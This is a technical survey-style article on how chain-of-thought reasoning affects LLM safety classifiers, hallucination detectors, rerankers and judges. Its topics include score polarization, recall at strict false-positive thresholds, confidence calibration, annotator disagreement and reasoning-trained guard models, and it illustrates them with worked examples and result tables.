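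To see how this happens, the researchers cut chains of thought short after each token and measured the label probability. For one harmless ToxicChat message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The average over all false positives also rose steadily. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a case counts as a false positive only if its score ends above 0.5, and selecting such cases would produce a rising curve even if reasoning moved scores at random. The averages do show that, when the model wrongly flags a case, it ends up giving the wrong label a probability close to 1 on average.

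A more accurate classifier can have lower recall. For example, suppose a model scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, once directly and once after reasoning.

| Score | Direct, harmful | Direct, harmless | After reasoning, harmful | After reasoning, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 92 |

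At a threshold of 0.5, the direct scores give 160 correct verdicts out of 200 (80%), and the scores after reasoning give 182 (91%). ROC AUC is also higher after reasoning, at 0.91 compared with 0.85.

A 1% limit allows one false alarm. With direct scores, the model can flag everything at 0.90, which catches 50 harmful messages and one harmless one. After reasoning, eight harmless messages share the top score with 90 harmful ones. If those scores are exactly equal, any threshold flags either all 98 messages or none of them, so the model must flag none to stay within the limit, and its recall is zero. If tiny random differences separate the scores, the model can flag messages from the highest score down and stop just before the second harmless one, which catches 20 harmful messages on average.

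Recall at a given false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching every score towards 0 or 1 by a rule that preserves their order would not lower recall. The drop in recall comes from losing the order among the texts that the model flags.

One can check for this loss in the published figures. Suppose a classifier at its default threshold has recall R and false-positive rate f, with f above 1%, and suppose its scores put the flagged texts in a random order. On a large test set, tightening the threshold to 1% false positives would then keep the same fraction of the harmful texts as of the harmless ones:

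recall at 1% ≈ R × (1% / f)

With reasoning, QwQ-32B flagged 81.7% of the unsafe texts in BeaverTails and 17.3% of the safe ones. If it had ranked the flagged texts at random, it would have caught 4.7% of the unsafe texts at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 5.0%. On SafeRLHF, it caught 2.1%, compared with 2.7% for a random ranking. On these two datasets, the highest scores gave almost no information about which flags were right. They gave some on ToxicChat, where it caught 19.3%, compared with 8.5% for a random ranking. On XSTest, the trained Llama classifier with reasoning did worse than a random ranking. It caught 97.4% of the harmful responses at the default threshold but none at 1% false positives, so some harmless responses must have had the highest scores. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at 1% false positives.

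### Asking for a number instead

If token scores lose their gradations after reasoning, a stated confidence might preserve them. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a label and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the safety task, and compared the stated confidence with the token score under the same prompt. The table gives average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
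|---|---|---|
| Token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Verbalized confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Verbalized confidence does badly because its steps are coarse. If more than 1% of the harmless texts get the highest score, there is no usable threshold. With thinking off, its recall was exactly zero on five of the nine test sets. Yet the two kinds of score mostly put texts in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 with thinking off and 0.81 with it on. This correlation is calculated over the whole list, so the top 1% hardly affects it.

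Token scores have a large advantage over verbalized confidence only when the model doesn't reason. When it does, the averages are almost equal, and verbalized confidence was better on three test sets. On OpenAI Moderation, verbalized confidence reached 29.0%, compared with 6.7% for the token score with reasoning and 23.2% for the token score without it. This fits polarization, because token scores that have moved to the extremes distinguish between texts little better than coarse verbalized scores do.

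QwQ-32B's token-score recall with reasoning was also about twice as high under this prompt as in the main comparison (16.8% against 8.1%), while its recall without reasoning hardly changed. The size of the loss from reasoning therefore depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

Calibration studies instead measure whether confidence matches accuracy on average, and their results on reasoning conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports better calibration with reasoning in 33 of 36 settings, but *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning raises confidence most when the answer is wrong.

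### Exceptions and repairs

On CovidQA, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Recall rose this much because the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold, so it had to eliminate just over half of its false alarms to meet the 1% limit. On the safety task, its false-alarm rate averaged 17.3%, so it had to eliminate about 94% of its false alarms.

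On CovidQA, reasoning also raised recall for K2-Think, the DeepSeek-R1 model, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, but lowered it for Qwen2.5-7B and both Lynx models. Chegini and colleagues changed "can hurt recall" in the paper's title to "hurts recall" for the final version, published in March 2026, but the earlier wording fits the CovidQA results better.

The most effective fix they found was to run both modes and average the two scores with equal weight. On CovidQA this ensemble reached 79.2%, better than either mode alone. The toy example shows why this can work. After reasoning, every score is close to 0 or 1, so the average is above 0.5 exactly when the reasoned verdict is "harmful", and accuracy stays at 91%. But the direct score now determines the order of messages within each verdict. If reasoning flags all 50 harmful messages that had a direct score of 0.90, each has an average of about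 0.95. The only other message that can reach that average is the one harmless message that also had a direct score of 0.90, so recall at one false alarm returns to 50%.

The ensemble needs a direct score that ranks texts well, and it can't improve much on that score where reasoning adds little. Chegini and colleagues report the ensemble's results on the safety task for the five ordinary models. Its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was at most 1.3 points above the recall without reasoning, and for Qwen2.5-32B it was 3.1 points below. A guard model that needs only high recall at a strict threshold could skip the reasoning and save nearly all of the computation. The ensemble makes more sense for detecting hallucinations, where the better mode varies from one test set to another.

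Another repair, tested by Chegini and colleagues, is to tell the models to answer "Unsafe" only if their certainty reaches a set level, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With thinking on and a required certainty of 90%, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference with thinking off, probably because a reasoning model settles doubtful cases while it writes, before anyone can apply a threshold to its score. The instruction would then raise the standard of evidence during the reasoning, so that a doubtful text ends with a score near 0 instead of near 1. Even with this instruction, the models usually did better without reasoning.

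### Averaging over several chains of thought

Neither repair deals with the fact that each score depends on a single sampled chain of thought. Let x be the text, r a chain of thought and y the label. The model's overall probability for the label is an average over every chain it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over all chains r. A score read after one chain is p(y | x, r) for a single r. If the model samples r from its own distribution, that score is right on average, but it can be far off in any one run.

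When the reasoning ends in a firm conclusion, p(unsafe | x, r) is close to 1 or 0, so the sum is roughly q, the share of chains that conclude "Unsafe". A single chain returns a score of about 1 with probability q and about 0 otherwise. This score has variance q(1 − q), the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1 with that average. Averaging over k independent chains reduces the variance to q(1 − q)/k and allows intermediate scores again.

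Suppose 95% of reasoning chains conclude "Unsafe" for a harmful message and 30% do for a harmless one. With one chain per message, the harmless message gets a score near 1 in 30% of runs, and in those runs its score looks like a harmful message's. Sampling several chains helps because it shows how often the model concludes "Unsafe", which a single chain can't. With eight chains per message and a rule that at least seven must conclude "Unsafe", the model flags the harmful message 94% of the time and the harmless one 0.13% of the time.

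Averaging can't correct a wrong answer that the chains agree on. If 99% of chains conclude that a harmless message is "Unsafe", the message stays at the top of the ranking however many chains the model writes. Such agreement may be common in moderation. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that resampling the chain changed a guard model's majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Eight chains that each give a firm verdict also produce only nine possible scores, so a strict threshold may fall inside a large group of ties. Reasoning with k chains also takes k times as much compute.

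The formula also doesn't guarantee that the average will match the score the same model gives with thinking off. The two would match for an ideally consistent model, but a real model may have learned to answer differently after an empty thinking block.

### A test on search results

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, found polarization in a different task and also tried averaging. A reranker sorts the passages from a simple search so that the most relevant come first. The models in this study were asked about each passage separately, and the passage's score was the probability that the model would answer "true" rather than "false" to whether it was relevant. Jedidi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 386,000 labeled query-passage pairs, once with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included and once without it.

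The table shows the 7B models' results on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning to match with the right passages. Results are measured by NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten.

| | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason, one chain | 57.4 | 27.8 |
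| Trained to reason, average of eight chains | 59.2 | 30.7 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

On one of the MS MARCO test sets, the reranker trained without reasoning gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the one that reasoned gave almost none a score in that range. In one example, the query asks how to treat a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compares jammed fingers with broken ones. The reranker that reasoned wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant", but it had to pick one of two labels, and the score was 0.999. The reranker trained without reasoning gave the same passage 0.374.

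With eight chains of thought, 20% of scores fell in the middle range, and the ranking improved by 1.8 points on MS MARCO and 2.9 on BRIGHT. Classification hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from better ordering, as expected from the derivation. But the model still only did as well as it had when it wrote no chain of thought, and on MS MARCO it remained more than three points behind the reranker that was never trained to reason.

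This is independent evidence that reasoning polarizes token scores, and it agrees with the narrower score distributions that Wang and colleagues saw in judges. It is less direct evidence about strict thresholds, because a reranker needs intermediate scores for partly relevant passages, whereas a safety benchmark has only two labels.

### Whether polarization is the whole cause

Polarization does not seem to be the only reason reasoning rerankers do worse than direct ones. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried several fixes for it on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained rerankers to give a grade from 0 to 4 as well as a true-or-false label, which should teach them to distinguish intermediate degrees of relevance. Both reasoning and direct rerankers improved, but the reasoning ones were still 2 to 11 points behind on the two web-search test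 sets.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels raised the reasoning models' classification accuracy to at least that of the direct models in eight of nine comparisons. But the reasoning models still ranked passages worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. In another test, a second model read the passage and the finished reasoning, then produced only the score. It also did worse than direct scoring.

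Chen and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a bottleneck. The network's internal state can represent fine degrees of relevance, but a written argument for "relevant" or "not relevant" preserves few of them. This would also limit the benefit of averaging over several chains of reasoning. Averaging can show that a model's conclusions about a text vary, but it can't separate two texts if every chain reaches the same conclusion about both, even if their direct scores would differ.

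In their most direct test, Qwen3-8B wrote the label, then the reasoning, then the label again. Ranking passages by the first label's probability gave 72.7 on one of the web-search sets, and ranking by the second gave 68.2. They attribute the difference to the reasoning alone. However, the model could see its first label when it wrote the second, and copying that label would push the second label's probability toward 0 or 1 even without the reasoning.

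The reasoning can't be a strict bottleneck, either, because the model can still draw on the original text when it produces the label. More likely, the model learns during training to follow the conclusion it has just written. If so, a different training method might remove the problem, a possibility Chen and colleagues leave open.

### Labels, thresholds and model size

Recall at a strict threshold is very sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts labeled harmless, but 20 of them are actually harmful. A perfect classifier that gave every harmful text about the same score would mix those 20 in with the texts correctly labeled harmful. It would reach the 1% limit after flagging ten of the 20, and by then it would have flagged only about half of the correctly labeled harmful texts, so its measured recall would be about 50%. If reasoning makes a model more certain that the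 mislabeled texts are harmful, label errors will make reasoning look worse than it is.

The safety benchmarks probably contain many disputed labels. On SafeRLHF, no model in either mode exceeded 71% accuracy. The ordinary models had to judge whether a text was safe without being given a definition of "safe", while each benchmark applied its own. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about policy. This affects the hallucination results less, because the prompt there explained what counted as support. Reasoning still lowered average recall on that task.

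The averages also use a separate threshold for each test set. An operator would have to choose one threshold for all traffic before knowing the labels, which would probably lower recall in both modes. Lynx-70B's recall figures on FinanceBench are identical to Lynx-8B's, which appears to be a copying error and makes Lynx-70B's average gap of about three points unreliable.

All eleven models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2025. A much stronger model might give equally polarized scores after reasoning without becoming a worse detector. If it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless texts at the default threshold, it would already meet the limit, and how it ranked the flagged texts would no longer matter.

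## How reasoning changes stated confidence

Applying a strict threshold only requires scores that rank cases well, but someone who reads "90% confident" next to a verdict needs to know whether about nine in ten such verdicts are right. The results of four studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes these numbers more trustworthy.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

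ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.100, so stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. The classifier is overconfident in the top two bins and slightly underconfident in the bottom one, but ECE does not measure the direction of the error.

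A classifier can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. If it gives 73% confidence for every verdict and is right 73% of the time, its ECE is zero. A classifier that gives 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one separates them perfectly, but if half its verdicts are wrong, its ECE is 0.485. Calibration studies therefore often also report ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. This is different from the AUC of a guard model's "unsafe" score. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

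ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.45 if it is right half the time and 0.05 if it is right 90% of the time. Reasoning that raises accuracy can therefore lower ECE even if the model's stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks. ECE and accuracy had a nearly perfect negative correlation for three of the models and a weaker one, −0.69, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

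### Reasoning that considers other answers

The best evidence that reasoning improves calibration comes from Yoon and colleagues, who found an improvement in 33 of 36 settings. They compared reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models from the same families. Both kinds wrote step-by-step reasoning and then chose one of ten confidence levels, so the study compares long, exploratory reasoning with shorter, more direct reasoning.

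Higher accuracy does not explain the whole improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered 71.8% of questions correctly and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output answered 72.7% correctly, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.129 and 0.042. The original Qwen model gave more than four fifths of its answers one of the top two confidence levels.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove parts of the reasoning model's text, then gave the edited text back to the reasoning model and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

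| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning left the model about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all. The edited text kept only the parts that supported the final answer, and the model became overconfident. This makes sense because the model is more likely to be wrong when it considers several plausible answers, and the edited text no longer showed whether it had.

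Removing the hedges made the model's stated confidence less calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%.

Two other experiments support the same explanation. When the prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning, the ECE of an ordinary model, GLM-4-32B, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA. When Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the text got longer, while the ordinary models' did not. However, adding the word "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue after it had finished did not reliably improve calibration.

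Qwen3-32B's results with thinking on match those of QwQ-32B to three decimal places on all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. This affects six of the 36 settings. It also makes the Qwen3-32B comparison unreliable, which should be the cleanest in the study because no other model ran in both modes.

### Why other studies found the opposite

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. The model was given sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which labels many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had to predict the missing label. Its overconfidence was 6% with no reasoning and 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task, in which the model rated the strength of the evidence that something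 causes cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

These figures describe how confident the model thought the scientists were. The model never stated its confidence in its own answers, and it could overrate the scientists' confidence while being suitably unsure of its own guess. Lacombe and colleagues found something closer to a shift in criterion, in which the model needs less evidence before it chooses a high label. That matters for any classifier that grades severity or strength of evidence, but it doesn't contradict the result of Yoon and colleagues.

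The effect on accuracy was also less clear than the title suggests. On the climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points. On the cancer task, reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and the largest budget did not restore it. Web search raised accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%, which Lacombe and colleagues take as a sign that the model lacked evidence rather than reasoning. But the search may have found the source reports, which print the correct label after each statement.

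Mei and colleagues did ask models about their own answers, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Their most quoted result is that, on questions a model answered wrongly at every level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet between low and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero in every bin, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration. If a model were 7 points underconfident in every bin and reasoning raised its confidence by 7 points on every question, its overall calibration would become perfect, but its ECE on the wrong answers would still rise by 7 points.

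Across all questions, the two models' average calibration improved with more reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. Even so, more reasoning made wrong answers harder to catch when only low-confidence verdicts are sent to a human reviewer. The token scores of safety classifiers had a similar problem.

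The difference between GPQA and SimpleQA suggests that reasoning improves calibration on questions a model can work out and harms it on those whose answers it has to recall. TriviaQA doesn't fit this pattern, because it also tests recall. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used SimpleQA to test the same two models as Yoon and colleagues, and found the opposite order. Qwen2.5-32B was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.623, compared with 0.702 for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

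Difficulty explains this better than recall does. On SimpleQA, the reasoning model was right 7.3% of the time. With an ECE of about 0.70, it must have been overconfident at nearly every level, so its average stated confidence was about 77%. On TriviaQA, an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.042 put its average confidence between 68% and 77%. The model therefore seems to have been at least as confident on questions it nearly always got wrong as on questions it usually got right. It was very well calibrated on TriviaQA partly because the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match its confidence. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts.

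Zeng and colleagues found that training on reasoning raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 9.7% to 65.7% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.752 to 0.240. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 85% to 90%, so ECE fell because the model was right more often, not because it became less confident. Its confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with ROC AUC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

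Reasoning training also made the smaller models less likely to decline to answer. On two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave no answer 2,492 times, compared with 76 times for the version trained on reasoning. Most of the extra answers were wrong.

On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning chains had lower accuracy but also lower stated confidence, so ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens. Because the models chose these lengths themselves, the result suggests that they stated lower confidence on questions they were more likely to get wrong. It doesn't show how a larger token budget would change accuracy or confidence on the same question.

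Most of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. Exploratory reasoning generally gave better calibration than short, direct reasoning, especially when the questions were not far beyond the model's ability. Giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget had smaller effects, sometimes improving calibration and sometimes worsening it.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

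The models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier, but tests on newer ones also suggest that extra effort makes little difference beyond a certain point. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions at three effort levels. The model's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. Lower is better, and random guessing with suitable confidence would score 0.1875. With so few questions, the difference between standard and high effort means little. The improvement over low effort may partly come from more right answers, since the Brier score rewards those too. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each.

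Models show much worse overconfidence when asked for a range instead of a percentage. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They also asked for a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Higher effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value.

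A statistical correction largely solved this problem. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions, measured how far the estimates missed relative to the width of their ranges, and used the result to widen the ranges for the remaining questions. Most combinations of model, effort and dataset then came close to 95% coverage. A similar correction can recalibrate a classifier if its overconfidence is consistent and someone has labeled enough cases, but it can't separate a right verdict from a wrong one if both have the same score.

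Results for other tasks are mixed. *QuantSightBench* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration in forecasting, though GPT-5.1 gained little. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer questions about a video when the video doesn't contain the answer. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 4 to 13 percentage points more of these questions, but another model declined fewer. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget barely changed its calibration score. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

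When a model states its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether a particular answer is right. A system needs the first kind to decide which cases deserve reasoning and the second to decide which verdicts a person should check.

### When people disagree about the label

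Calibration assumes that each case has a right answer. But careful people often disagree about whether a post is hate speech or a reply is helpful, and a classifier may need to predict how many of them would choose each label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model the guidelines that the annotators had probably used and asked what percentage of annotators would apply the label.

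The study gave special attention to cases where a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table shows the average error on these cases, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no solved examples. The reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output, and the ordinary models are their closest counterparts.

| | Ordinary, no reasoning | Ordinary, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
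|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Ordinary chain of thought gave the best predictions on all five tasks. The reasoning models did worse, but on four tasks they still did better than ordinary models that wrote no reasoning. With five solved examples in the prompt, they fell behind those models on four of the five tasks. Forcing them to reason for longer did not reliably improve their predictions.

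Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's responses focused on what the guidelines implied, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while DeepSeek-V3's responses covered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, encourages DeepSeek-R1's approach.

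This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models are better calibrated. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful. A model that labels the post hateful with 100% confidence has no calibration error if the majority label counts as the truth. But if a moderator reads the 100% as the share of people who would agree, the figure is 40 points too high. A well-calibrated guard model could therefore fail to send contested posts to human reviewers, because it is rightly confident about the majority label.

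Drawing several chains of thought doesn't solve this either. Ni and colleagues also estimated the split by asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers, but on the most divided cases, asking directly for a percentage gave better predictions in 98% of comparisons. Disagreement between different models may be more useful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with each other more on texts that people also disagreed about. In the studies where human coders were more consistent, the models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

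### Estimating confidence with a second model

A developer can also leave the confidence estimate to a separate model. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues did this at the security company CrowdStrike, where analysts decide which alerts from Windows computers are real attacks (*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, 2026). They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B to reason about an alert and then label it malicious or benign. As with the safety classifiers, reasoning pushed the label's probability close to 1 whether the label was right or wrong.

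They therefore trained a second copy of the model as a calibrator. Given the alert and the classifier's reasoning and label, it outputs "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability of "correct" serves as the confidence. They built its training data by running the classifier four times on each of 388,336 human-labeled alerts. Without this training, the calibrator's scores clustered around 0.73 and no threshold met the required precision, so recall was zero.

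The analysts were willing to close benign alerts automatically if 98% of the closures were right, and to prioritise malicious ones if 99% of those decisions were right. Khanna and colleagues chose thresholds to meet these targets on one set of alerts, then tested them on alerts from the following week. They compared the system with a model trained to give the label directly. The table shows the test results in percent, along with the direct model's results at a looser threshold.

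| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign alerts** | | |
| Direct label, strict threshold | 98.3 | 21.8 |
| Direct label, looser threshold | 89.2 | 75.6 |
| Reasoning and calibrator, strict threshold | 90.8 | 64.8 |
| **Malicious alerts** | | |
| Direct label, strict threshold | 98.3 | 34.7 |
| Direct label, looser threshold | 98.1 | 45.7 |
| Reasoning and calibrator, strict threshold | 98.9 | 53.0 |

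The paper emphasises the 43-point gain in benign recall, but the reasoning system also wrongly closed many more malicious alerts. For every 1,000 benign alerts, it would correctly close 648 and wrongly close about 66 malicious ones, compared with 218 and about four for the direct model. With its looser threshold, the direct model has similar precision to the reasoning system and higher recall, so much of the gain may come from accepting more errors. The result for malicious alerts is stronger, because the reasoning system had both higher precision and higher recall.

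Reasoning doesn't seem to have made the labels themselves more accurate. The reasoning system labeled 82.6% of the test alerts correctly. At its loosest threshold, the direct model correctly identified 75.6% of benign alerts and 88.6% of malicious ones. If about 40% of alerts were benign, as the results for a sample of 1,000 imply, the direct model labeled at least 83% of them all correctly.

The benefit for malicious alerts could come from the reasoning, the calibrator or both. Khanna and colleagues argue that the reasoning gives the calibrator more information than the alert alone, because the calibrator can check whether the reasoning supports the label. Testing this would require a calibrator for the direct model, trained on the same alerts but without the reasoning. On new data, the calibrator's precision on benign alerts fell from 98.0% to 90.8% in one week, while the direct model's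 fell by only 0.6 points. A company using such a system would therefore need to keep checking it against new human labels.

An alternative that takes less computation is to estimate confidence from the judge's internal activity. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to that activity, that estimates how likely a reasoning judge's verdict is to be right. The probe doesn't require a second language model or repeated runs, but it does require the judge's internal states, which companies selling access to closed models don't usually provide.

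## Content moderation with and without reasoning

Most guard models read a message and immediately give a label. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) argues that this makes the models less accurate, gives moderators no explanation, and limits the models to the categories of harm they learned in training. Several groups have since trained guards on written explanations and reported large gains. But when one researcher trained the same small model with and without reasoning, the difference on standard benchmarks disappeared. The main remaining argument for reasoning is that it may help a guard apply rules it wasn't trained on.

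### What the first reasoning guards showed

GuardReasoner gives three labels: whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. (The third describes another model's behaviour, and is separate from a model's own decision to refuse.)

Liu and colleagues started with about 127,000 labeled examples. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning first and the labels second. In a second stage, they had the models answer each training example several times and kept the examples that got both right and wrong answers. They trained the models to prefer the right answers, giving more weight to examples with more wrong answers.

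Their measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. Like accuracy, it can change when a guard merely becomes stricter or more lenient.

The 8B model averaged 84.1% F1 over the three tasks, while Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, scored 63.3%. The best guard that gives only labels, the 7B WildGuard, scored 82.0%, about two points below the 8B model.

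Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on examples from BeaverTails, with explanations written by larger models. ThinkGuard gives its label before its explanation, so the explanation can't affect the label, although they describe the result as slow thinking. They also trained a version that explains first. The table shows results on BeaverTails in percent. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the harm categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

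| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 65.2 | 49.4 |
| Trained on labels only | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| Label, then explanation (ThinkGuard) | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| Explanation, then label | 78.1 | 69.3 |

ThinkGuard's macro F1 is 27 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and training on labels alone accounts for 26 of those points. The only version that reasons before it answers did worse than the label-only version on both measures.

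ThinkGuard had a clearer advantage on data from other sources. Its F1 averaged 74.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 72.3% for the label-only version, and the gain was largest on ToxicChat. Since ThinkGuard produces the label before the explanation, this gain must come from training on explanations. That is plausible, because explanations contain information about why a text is harmful that labels lack.

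### The same model trained both ways

Comparing GuardReasoner with Llama Guard 3 is a poor test of whether reasoning helps, because the two models were also trained on different examples with different definitions of harm. Several of GuardReasoner's benchmarks come from the same datasets as its training examples, which would raise its scores with or without reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a researcher has to train the same base model twice on the same examples, once with the reasoning and once without it.

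Na trained two copies of each model on GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples, one to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both copies used the same examples, optimizer and training schedule, and Na repeated each training run three times. The table gives average F1 in percent. Its first row shows a similar comparison that Liu and colleagues had run earlier.

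| | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (Liu and colleagues) | 81.01 | 74.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Na) | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base, 220M parameters (Na) | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large, 395M parameters (Na) | – | 82.90 |

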